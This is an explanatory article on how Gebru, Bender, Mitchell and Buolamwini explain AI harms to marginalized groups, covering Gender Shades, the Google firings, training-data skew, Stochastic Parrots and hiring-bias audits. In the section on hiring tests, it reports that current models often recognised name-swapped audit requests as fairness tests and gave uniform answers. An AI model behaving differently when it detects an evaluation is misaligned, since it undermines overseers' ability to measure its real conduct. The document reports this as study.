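# How Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Buolamwini explain the harms of language models to marginalized groups

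## The scholars, their earlier evidence and the firings at Google

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini study the harm that artificial intelligence does to people with little power. They broadly argue that companies build AI systems from data produced by an unequal society, and that the systems perpetuate this inequality while appearing neutral. In their view, people who are already disadvantaged suffer most of the harm, and those who build and deploy the systems are responsible. The argument reached a wide public through "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on language models that Bender and Gebru wrote with Mitchell and others. Buolamwini had no part in that paper, and the four do not agree on everything. Much of their reasoning predates the paper and comes from work on search engines and facial analysis software.

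### The four researchers

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family and came to the United States as a refugee. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that she designed audio circuits at Apple before earning a Stanford doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For her doctorate, she identified 22 million cars in Google Street View pictures of 200 American cities and used their makes and models to predict who lived nearby. She later wondered whether the crime data she had used reflected biased policing. She also started the email list that grew into Black in AI, a network for Black researchers.

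Mitchell is an expert in software that generates language from images. At Microsoft, she noticed that a system she was training captioned a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". She moved to Google in 2016, set up a small Ethical AI team the next year, and brought in Gebru to co-lead it in 2018.

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. In September 2020 Gebru wrote to ask whether Bender had published anything on the ethics of the new language models. She had not, and the two decided to write something together.

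Buolamwini, a Ghanaian American computer scientist, came to the subject as a master's student at MIT, when face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the same program had worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues. She had taken the code ready-made from the internet, and it came with no warning that it might work better on some people than on others. She uses the term "coded gaze" to describe how the priorities and prejudices of the people who build a technology become part of it, usually unintentionally. The head of quality assurance at one company later told her they regretted not testing on darker-skinned faces, which would have taken more effort than the company needed to sell the product.

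### Language models, training data and post-training

A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. To write, the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nobody enters these probabilities by hand. They come from the training data, meaning the text, images or other examples from which a model learns its patterns, and for language models most of that text comes from the web. By Simonite's figures, BERT, the model that Google brought into its search engine in 2019, learned from 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 from almost half a trillion. (BERT fills gaps in a text and does not continue it, but it learns from text in much the same way.)

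Language models reproduce patterns in the text they are trained on. Gmail's Smart Reply, an older feature that suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. After a member of the Ethical AI team raised this with an engineer on the product, Google changed the feature to stop using gendered pronouns.

Post-training is the training that follows the text-prediction stage. Developers often have people rate sample answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that score well, which shapes its tone, the opinions it expresses and what it refuses to do. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with almost no post-training, while today's chatbots have had a great deal. Evidence about a model before post-training may therefore not apply to the chatbot a company later builds from it.

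### What Google returned for "black girls"

In the best-known early example of the argument, Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and media, typed "black girls" into Google at the start of the 2010s and got pornography. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) describes repeating the search on her own laptop and again getting a page full of porn. She had expected her long history of reading Black feminist texts and watching related videos on that laptop to shift the results. Noble told Digital Trends that the first page had been "almost exclusively pornography or highly sexualized content", and that over the next year she found much the same for Asian girls and Latinas. None of these searches contained a word like "sex". A search for "white girls" gave very different results. The book's cover shows a search box's suggested endings for "why are black women so", including "angry", "loud",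 "mean" and "lazy".

Noble argues that Google is an advertising business and that the order of its search results is partly a commercial outcome, not just a mirror of what people look for and click on. Advertisers pay for keywords, and site owners pay specialists to push their pages up the list. Pornography companies had more money and skill to put into the words "black girls" than anyone speaking for Black girls did. Noble also blames the code, because engineers decide what a ranking formula rewards and can do so without considering how it will treat Black women. But she does not regard the episode as a bug, because a better formula would not change the commercial incentive. She calls the wider pattern "technological redlining", after the American practice of refusing loans and insurance to Black neighborhoods.

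By 2012 Google had changed its ranking, and pornography no longer dominated the results for that search. The change counts against the mirror defense, because the company could evidently alter its results. It also suggests that a company can fix one embarrassing query without changing its business model. Noble's searches document the results well, but she made them from outside the company, on particular dates, and Google keeps its ranking formula secret. Nobody can use them to work out how much of the blame belongs to users' clicks, paid promotion or the code.

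### Gender Shades

Noble worked from examples, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) took measurements in *Gender Shades*. They first examined benchmarks, the standard collections of pictures that engineers use to score face-analysis systems. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, was designed to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of the 500 people in it had lighter skin. In Adience, a 2014 benchmark for classifying gender and age, 86.2% of the 2,194 people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

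So they built a new dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women hold a large share of the seats in these parliaments, and average skin color differs greatly between the African and European countries. In the dataset, 53.6% of the people had lighter skin and 44.6% were women.

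Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the portraits by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and include many skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and had a surgical dermatologist assign the final labels. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They concede that the scale is coarse and skewed toward light skin. They labeled gender based on names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products they tested offered only two.

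In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Each system had to label a face male or female, a task on which guessing succeeds half the time. The table shows the percentage of faces each system got wrong.

| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
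| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's system was right 93.7% of the time overall, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company might call a product ready for market on such a number. But the overall error is only an average of the four subgroup errors, each weighted by that subgroup's share of the portraits:

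0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

Darker-skinned women are about a fifth of the portraits but account for 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points of error, or about 70% of all the mistakes. If the four error rates stayed the same but the groups had the proportions of IJB-A, where lighter-skinned men are 59.4% of the people, the overall error would fall to about 2.2% without any change to the system. This is only an illustration, since IJB-A's pictures are harder than official portraits. A developer who tested on a benchmark with those proportions would see almost 98% accuracy and might well stop looking for problems.

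Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin tone alone would also have missed the size of the problem. Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and got 6.0% of lighter-skinned women wrong, but it got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong. This is an intersectional effect, in which people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can fare worse than the separate effects would suggest. Buolamwini takes the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that US courts kept rejecting Black women's discrimination claims unless the women could prove discrimination against all women or against all Black people.

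Because the European portraits tended to be sharper, Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of good and even quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and no one else. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin might not be fully responsible for the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. This remained a hypothesis because none of the companies had disclosed its training data.

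### The second audit and Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' systems in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. According to Buolamwini, the companies publicly credited better training data, which fits the earlier hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The companies could also have studied the benchmark by then, so a test on new faces would have been stronger evidence of a general improvement.

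Raji and Buolamwini added two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women's faces. Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 6.60% and 22.50% respectively. Being named seems to have led companies to fix their products, while the unnamed competitors did worse, but five companies are too few to establish this.

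Amazon immediately called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post on the blog of its cloud division, AWS. Its main objection, in the extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, was that the auditors had used facial analysis as a stand-in for facial recognition. Facial analysis estimates a property such as gender from a picture, while facial recognition matches a face to other pictures of the same person, which is what police use it for. Amazon also said that its own extensive testing had given better results. Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, added in a press statement carried in Campus Safety's *Is Amazon’s Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?* that the auditors had not tested the latest version of Rekognition. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington,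 also criticized the news coverage for confusing the two technologies, which it compared to apple trees and apple sauce.

In her testimony, Buolamwini denied withholding her method, which had been public since her 2017 thesis. She said that researchers at IBM and Microsoft had obtained comparable results using the published guidelines. More than 70 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter defending the study.

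Amazon was right to distinguish gender classification from facial identification. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean that the police will misidentify 31% of Black women, and reporters did blur the two. As late as December 2020, Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quoted a description of Gender Shades as a study of facial recognition that "misidentified" dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had named gender classification in their subtitle and listed identification as future work. The distinction does not change their finding that Amazon was selling a gender classifier that failed on almost a third of darker-skinned women. The complaint about versions is fair but limited, since any audit describes a product on a given date.

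Gender Shades is even further from language models. A face classifier gives one of two answers, which someone can check, while a language model writes open-ended text that often has no single right answer, so error rates for one don't apply to the other. The method of testing subgroups separately and finding out who is in the data is still useful for language models. Gebru addressed what is in the data in a proposal called Datasheets for Datasets, modeled on the specification sheets she had used for electronic components at Apple. Developers would record what a dataset contains before training anything on it. This was hard to do for language models, because their developers had collected more web text than anyone could examine.

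### The dispute at Google

In the fall of 2020, Gebru and Mitchell, who then led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with three Google colleagues, Bender and one of Bender's students. "Stochastic Parrots" surveyed known problems of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. It reported no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

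In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and her team members' names from it. When Gebru asked why, her manager read her a confidential document that he had orders not to give her. By her recollection and notes, the complaints in it were that the paper was too bleak and treated its topics "casually". She wrote a six-page reply. Simonite reports that she then told Kacholia she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to settle her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference.

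Kacholia replied the following night that Google would not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She also called parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru announced on Twitter that she had been fired, and in the tweet that NDTV reproduced she gave the mailing-list message as the reason, not the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted "her decision to resign", and the company has kept to that account.

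The two versions share most of their facts. Gebru said she would leave if Google refused. But she wanted to settle a last date after her vacation, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported, and Google cut off her email account before she got back. She had not chosen to leave that day, so "fired" describes that part of the story better than "resigned." More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest.

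In the email that Platformer published, Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper for internal review one day before the conference deadline, when Google asks for two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models without citing later work that showed much greater efficiency, and discussed bias without citing recent work on reducing it. Gebru said she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper and had waited two months for their views. Many AI researchers found it odd that missing citations should lead to a retraction, since authors normally just add them. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

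Google's motives remain unclear. Gebru and others believe that the company suppressed criticism of a technology it hoped to profit from. An internal complaint by Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, gives this view some support. He said company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's own systems. Other people suspected a rivalry among Google's several responsible AI teams. Some colleagues also found Gebru too confrontational, and Google said its managers had withheld their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company.

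After Gebru's exit, Mitchell, convinced that sexism and racism had played a part in it, wrote a script to extract notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents from her corporate email. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement to Axios, reported in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company cited multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two statements can both be true, since Google's concerns what she did with the files and her lawyers' concerns why she was collecting them. Dean later told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity", and Google began to consider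 progress on diversity in its executives' reviews.

### Work outside the companies

Buolamwini had worked from outside the industry. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, after the episode with the mask, to audit AI systems and campaign for what she calls more ethical and inclusive technology. In her testimony to Congress, she also gave a reason for staying independent. Amazon had publicly attacked her research and later co-sponsored government grants for research on fairness in AI, which she said made her less inclined to apply for them.

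Gebru drew a similar conclusion from her time at Google. In 2021 she told Simonite that researchers needed an alternative to being paid by Google or the Defense Department. That December, a year after her exit, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does research independently of large technology companies and tries to start from the needs of communities that AI affects.

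In September 2026, Gebru was one of four recipients of the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize often called the "alternative Nobel". Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honors her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The foundation scheduled the ceremony for December 1 in Stockholm. Verso is taking preorders for her book *Deep Unlearning*, part autobiography and part manifesto, which is scheduled for release on March 2, 2027.

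## The claim that web text over-represents dominant views

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that even a dataset drawn from hundreds of millions of web pages does not reflect the full range of human opinion. They say web text over-represents the hegemonic view, meaning the outlook of a society's dominant groups when it passes as neutral or normal. They trace text from the writer to the model and expect people with less power to drop out at a higher rate at each stage.

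### How voices drop out

Young people and people in developed countries are more likely to be online. The sites that developers draw on have an even narrower range of users. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia, another common source, 8.8 to 15% of editors were women or girls.

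Harassment drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite research that documented several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them. People who leave stop adding text, and the site becomes less welcoming to others like them.

Some people who feel unwelcome on mainstream websites set up their own. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, find pages by following links, so they can easily miss a site that few others link to. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of older people in the US and UK who blog about age discrimination.

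Finally, developers filter the pages the crawler collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept pages that resembled those linked from Reddit, along with Wikipedia and books. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) leaves out any page containing one of about 400 banned words. Most of the words are sexual, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list includes "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter also removes pages that LGBTQ people write for each other.

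In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap, Mitchell and colleagues measured what the word list removed. They compared versions of C4 with and without the list, using software trained on tweets and census data to sort pages by dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics.

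The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the dialect, to check C4 pages that the same software had flagged. Even among the pages the software scored as most likely to be in the dialect, the readers found features of it in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Real African American English was therefore probably even scarcer in C4 than the 0.07% of pages that Dodge and colleagues reported, and the 42% removal rate partly reflects pages that were not in the dialect. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, so the finding that filtering disproportionately removes the dialect still holds.

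An invented example shows how modest losses add up. Suppose a group makes up 200 of every 1,000 people, and at each of the four stages (going online, staying, being crawled and surviving the filter) its members are four-fifths as likely as everyone else to get through. For simplicity, let the other 800 people always get through. The group shrinks from 200 to 160, 128, 102 and finally 82, and its share of the data is

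82 / (82 + 800) ≈ 9.3%

That is less than half its 20% share of the population. C4's word list was harsher than any single stage in this example. By the figures above, it kept 58% of the pages labeled African American English and 93.8% of the White-aligned ones, a ratio of about 0.62.

The example assumes that the same group loses representation at every stage, which Bender and colleagues did not show. Their evidence on crawling concerns older bloggers and their evidence on filtering concerns LGBTQ people, so a group that loses representation at one stage could keep it at another.

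### Who writes and what they think

The figures for Reddit and Wikipedia show who takes part in those sites but don't measure what those people think. Young men disagree with each other about most things, and GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit's users chose but did not necessarily write.

The paper's boldest claim is that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the US and UK populations. It cites no comparison of the two. The closest evidence it cites is an earlier finding that GPT-2's training data contained 63,000 documents from forums that Reddit had banned and 272,000 from unreliable news sites. This shows that such material was present, but not that the views were more common in the data than in the population. Testing the claim would require surveying how many people hold these views and measuring how much of the text expresses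 them.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made a rougher measurement of ordinary political views in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the data for the text-prediction stage, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. This makes it hard to equate "dominant" with "conservative", although white supremacist text could still be over-represented within the right-leaning part.

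### Value-lock

Bender and colleagues also worry about "value-lock", the risk that systems built on language models will keep older, less inclusive attitudes in place as society changes. Their example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned the older framing, and a movement that the media ignored might be missing from its training data entirely. Bender and colleagues doubt that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

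The evidence since then is fairly reassuring. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of the pages in C4 dated from 2011 to 2019, so most of the text was recent, although a recent page can express an old attitude. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with public opinion in different periods and found the closest match with contemporary views. Companies have replaced their models every year or so, and results in the hiring tests described below changed greatly between versions. Value-lock still seems a real risk for an organization that builds a product on one model and never updates it.

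### Goldberg's criticism

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, agreed with most of *Stochastic Parrots* but objected to its framing. He argued that size does not cause some of the problems the paper attributes to it, since a small model trained on bad text can be just as racist as a large one. He accepted that large datasets are not automatically diverse, but said this does not make them bad. Gebru replied on social media that "size" in the paper included the size of the data. Goldberg answered that nobody had given a reason to expect a lot of good text to be worse than a little.

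He is right about bias, since C4's word list would delete the same kinds of pages from a dataset a tenth of the size. But he overlooked documentation, which gets harder as a dataset grows. One commenter on his post added that larger models are harder to interpret and more expensive to study.

Goldberg's other objection was that the paper takes a political position without saying so. He read it as claiming that a good model should reflect the world as the authors think it should be, and he considered their outlook North American and left-leaning. He thought it was equally legitimate to want a model of language as people use it, including slurs. Software trained on text without slurs cannot detect them, and scholars who study a society through its texts need the offensive ones too. Commenters replied that the paper warned about possible harms and did not prescribe how every model should behave.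 Bender answered the general charge of one-sidedness differently, telling Tech Brew (2021) that so much other work discusses only the benefits.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls any attempt to turn a contested idea such as sexual harassment into an algorithm "necessarily political". But it says little in favor of modeling language as it is, and Goldberg was right that this option deserved consideration. His alternative has a problem, though, because filtered web text isn't a fair sample of how people use language either.

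### Whose opinions the models expressed

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. They scored agreement from 0 to 1 by how far one set of answers would have to shift along the scale to match the other. If a group always chose "a great deal" and a model always chose "a fair amount", one step away on a four-option scale, the score would be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

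The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models, davinci, which had no post-training, and text-davinci-003, which had been through post-training with human ratings.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

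The model without post-training was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the later model was closest to liberals and high earners. But the later model matched every group in the table less closely than the first did, including liberals. One reason is that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people within each group disagree. Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups closest to the later model resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. None of the nine models matched people over 65 or widowed people well.

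These results fit the hegemonic-view argument only in part. Models trained on web text alone gave answers slightly closer to those of poorer Americans, which does not fit the argument. Post-training moved the answers toward those of educated and wealthy people, who are dominant by most measures, but also toward those of liberals. Whether liberals are a dominant group in the United States is a political question, and Bender and colleagues offer no test for deciding which view is hegemonic. The models are also long obsolete, and the survey covered only Americans.

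Differences between countries fit the claim more closely. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that models agree more with people in the United States, Canada and Chile than with people in Myanmar or Egypt. Prompting a model in the local language brought its answers closer to local opinion in over 82% of cases.

### Hiring tests

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models screen job applicants and found that only the oldest model favored White men. If models simply absorbed the outlook of dominant groups, the others should have favored them too. The researchers borrowed a method from economists who study human employers, creating pairs of applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or White Americans. Each model had to answer yes or no to the applicants in 24,024 such pairs.

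GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, compared with a 1.6-point gap in a field experiment at large American companies. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results fail a stricter statistical test. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women.

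Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and their study included only one model from before 2024. Their results also conflict with those of other studies of older models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that, overall, models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of the models recommended lower pay for women.

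More realistic prompts can produce larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12%, even though every prompt warned against bias.

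In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) explicitly stated each applicant's race, gender and education. He collected 17,280 ratings from 18 models, which scored applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a job interview and an apartment. In all three settings, White men without degrees received the lowest average ratings and Black women with degrees the highest, with gaps of 2.94 points for the loan, 3.66 for the interview and 3.56 for the apartment. The average interview rating was almost 95, so this gap would matter mainly to an employer who ranked applicants or set a very high cutoff.

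Stating an applicant's race in the first lines of a prompt may also make it obvious that the prompt is a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, varying only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked identical applications under different names, they returned a tie every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually identified it as a fairness test. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic trait. The models may still have slightly favored Black names when rating applications one at a time.

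Some recent results suggest the opposite. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements given to six models that anyone can download. Assertive, stereotypically masculine wording lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores.

Together, the tests are evidence against a simple version of the argument, that biased web text leads to openly pro-White and pro-male decisions. They do not show that the web text is balanced, because post-training could have reversed or hidden what a model learned from it. Tests based on names can also miss prejudice that appears only when an applicant writes in dialect.

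### From the data to the answers

Most companies keep their training data secret, so Ceron and colleagues used open models to test whether political leanings in the data predict those in the answers. They counted the documents that supported or opposed a position in eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. They then had the models respond to 239 political statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times each with varied wording. The positions in the data and in the answers had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The post-training data leaned further left than the web text, with 4.46 to 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

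This is the best evidence that data and answers lean the same way, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The comparison covered only eight policy areas, and the datasets were so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that one model's answers would probably have matched another model's data almost as well. Dodge and colleagues said they hadn't shown a causal link in an earlier study of ethnicity either. They found that a model trained partly on C4 associated Jewish people with good qualities more often than it did Arab people, and that "Jewish" also appeared near more positive words in C4.

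A causal test would involve changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the answers. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, Mitchell (2024) asked Congress to fund controlled experiments of this kind, repeated as models grow. She said that the industry has no standard practice for measuring training data and no mature science of how the data affects a model's output. She also described giving a system she had built at Microsoft photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system, which she tested in 2015, produced a comment about how great the explosion was, because its training data was biased toward positive sentiment. Later, at Google, she found that collecting more data tended to reproduce the same biases.

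### Collecting only what can be documented

Bender and colleagues propose that developers choose what to include in a dataset, rather than take everything and try to remove the bad parts afterwards. They recommend seeking out communities that the web under-represents, much as some historians turn to oral histories because colonial views dominate the written record. They also recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as developers can document. Otherwise developers end up with "documentation debt", meaning a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document later.

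Gebru's datasheets record where a dataset came from and what it is for. Model cards, which Mitchell and her colleagues introduced at Google, record the same things about a finished model and report how well it works for different groups, much as Gender Shades did for face analysis. Mitchell told the senators that companies could show confidential details only to independent reviewers, under a nondisclosure agreement.

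C4's size did not make it impossible to document. Reading its 365 million pages at one minute each would take one person about 3,000 working years, but Dodge and colleagues learned a great deal about it after it was built by using samples and software. They could not reliably tell who had written the pages, and *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an open multilingual model, also warns that filtering a web crawl usually loses this information. For many commercial models, secrecy seems a bigger obstacle than size, because outsiders cannot get the data to sample it.

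The main objection is that the rule would make models less capable. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that these models had kept improving with more data, and Mitchell told the Senate that neural networks, the technology behind them, need a lot of data to work well. A company that followed the rule strictly would probably fall behind one that did not. Bender and colleagues answer partly that research should not depend on ever larger models, but this will not persuade a company that sells them. A compromise would be to publish large datasets for others to document. The developers of OLMo 3, one of the models Ceron studied, did this with more than four terabytes of text.

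Careful selection of web text does not guarantee better representation of marginalized groups. Of the datasets they examined, Deas and colleagues found the smallest share of African American Language, 0.0009% of documents, in FineWeb-Edu, whose creators had selected pages for their educational content.

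## How biased text is said to cause harm

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues describe how skewed training data could harm people. A model learns associations from the data and reproduces them in fluent text. Readers take the text for something a person meant, and the stereotypes in it spread. Some of the text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model.

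### From association to stereotype

Some of the biased text a model learns from is open abuse, such as racial slurs, and a word list can catch part of it. Much of the rest uses ordinary words. The phrase "woman doctor" implies that doctors are normally men. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" makes her sound childish and treats the sexism as normal, but no filter would block the word. Choosing between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal immigrants" means taking a side in a political argument. A model learns which words go together, so it learns these habits along with the grammar.

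To understand a sentence, people guess who wrote it, what that person knows and what they wanted to say. Bender and colleagues argue that people do this with any text in a language they speak, even when no person wrote it.

The harm depends on the reader. Readers who belong to the stereotyped group may feel insulted, or do worse at a task because they worry about confirming the stereotype. Other readers may pick up a prejudice or have an existing one reinforced, and later discriminate against someone.

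Bender and colleagues give no numbers for the last step, in which a model's text becomes training data. An invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose 10% of human-written passages about doctors contain a stereotype, a model produces it 1.2 times as often as its training data does, and 30% of each new dataset comes from the previous model. If r is the stereotype's rate in one dataset, its rate in the next is

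0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1.2 × r

Starting from 10%, the rate rises to 10.6%, then 10.8%, and levels off at about 10.9%. If models write 70% of the data, it levels off at almost 19%. The loop could therefore be trivial or serious, depending on how much of the data models write and how much they exaggerate what they have learned. If post-training brought the factor of 1.2 below 1, the stereotype would become rarer than it is in human writing. The example doesn't account for people possibly writing more stereotypes after reading them, which could make matters worse.

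### Representational and allocational harm

Representational harm comes from the way a text depicts a group, through stereotyping, insult or erasure. Examples include the phrases "woman doctor" and "both genders", the latter of which leaves out non-binary people. Allocational harm occurs when a system's decision deprives someone of a job, a loan, liberty or another good.

The same learned association can cause either kind of harm. Developers also use language models in software that sorts text, such as a program that ranks job applications. A biased association can lower an applicant's score there without anyone seeing a biased sentence. Bender and colleagues consider this case especially bad because neither the person using the software nor the person being scored can see what happened.

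Some evidence for this comes from hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which models screening résumés favored White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favored Black men's names over White men's. Most of the recent chatbots in the hiring tests described earlier did not favor White applicants. The type of software may explain the difference. Those tests mostly had a chatbot make a decision or give a rating, while Wilson and Caliskan used models that convert résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and compare them. Post-training meant to improve a chatbot's answers may not reduce bias in software like this.

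In the paper's most serious case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Machine translation had turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The harm was allocational because he lost his liberty, but the case is weak evidence of bias, since the software may have made a mistake unrelated to bias. Bender and colleagues use it instead to argue that fluent translation hides errors, because a reader who doesn't know the original language sees only a normal sentence.

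They also consider deliberate misuse. Researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such text, so that newcomers would think they were among many like-minded people.

### What "stochastic parrot" means

"Stochastic" means involving chance. Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning".

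The reasoning behind this comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. They separate form, meaning the marks or sounds that anyone can observe, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, or things that speakers want to get across. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to an intent it can convey, and understanding an expression means working out i from e. Text alone provides many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn how the two are connected.

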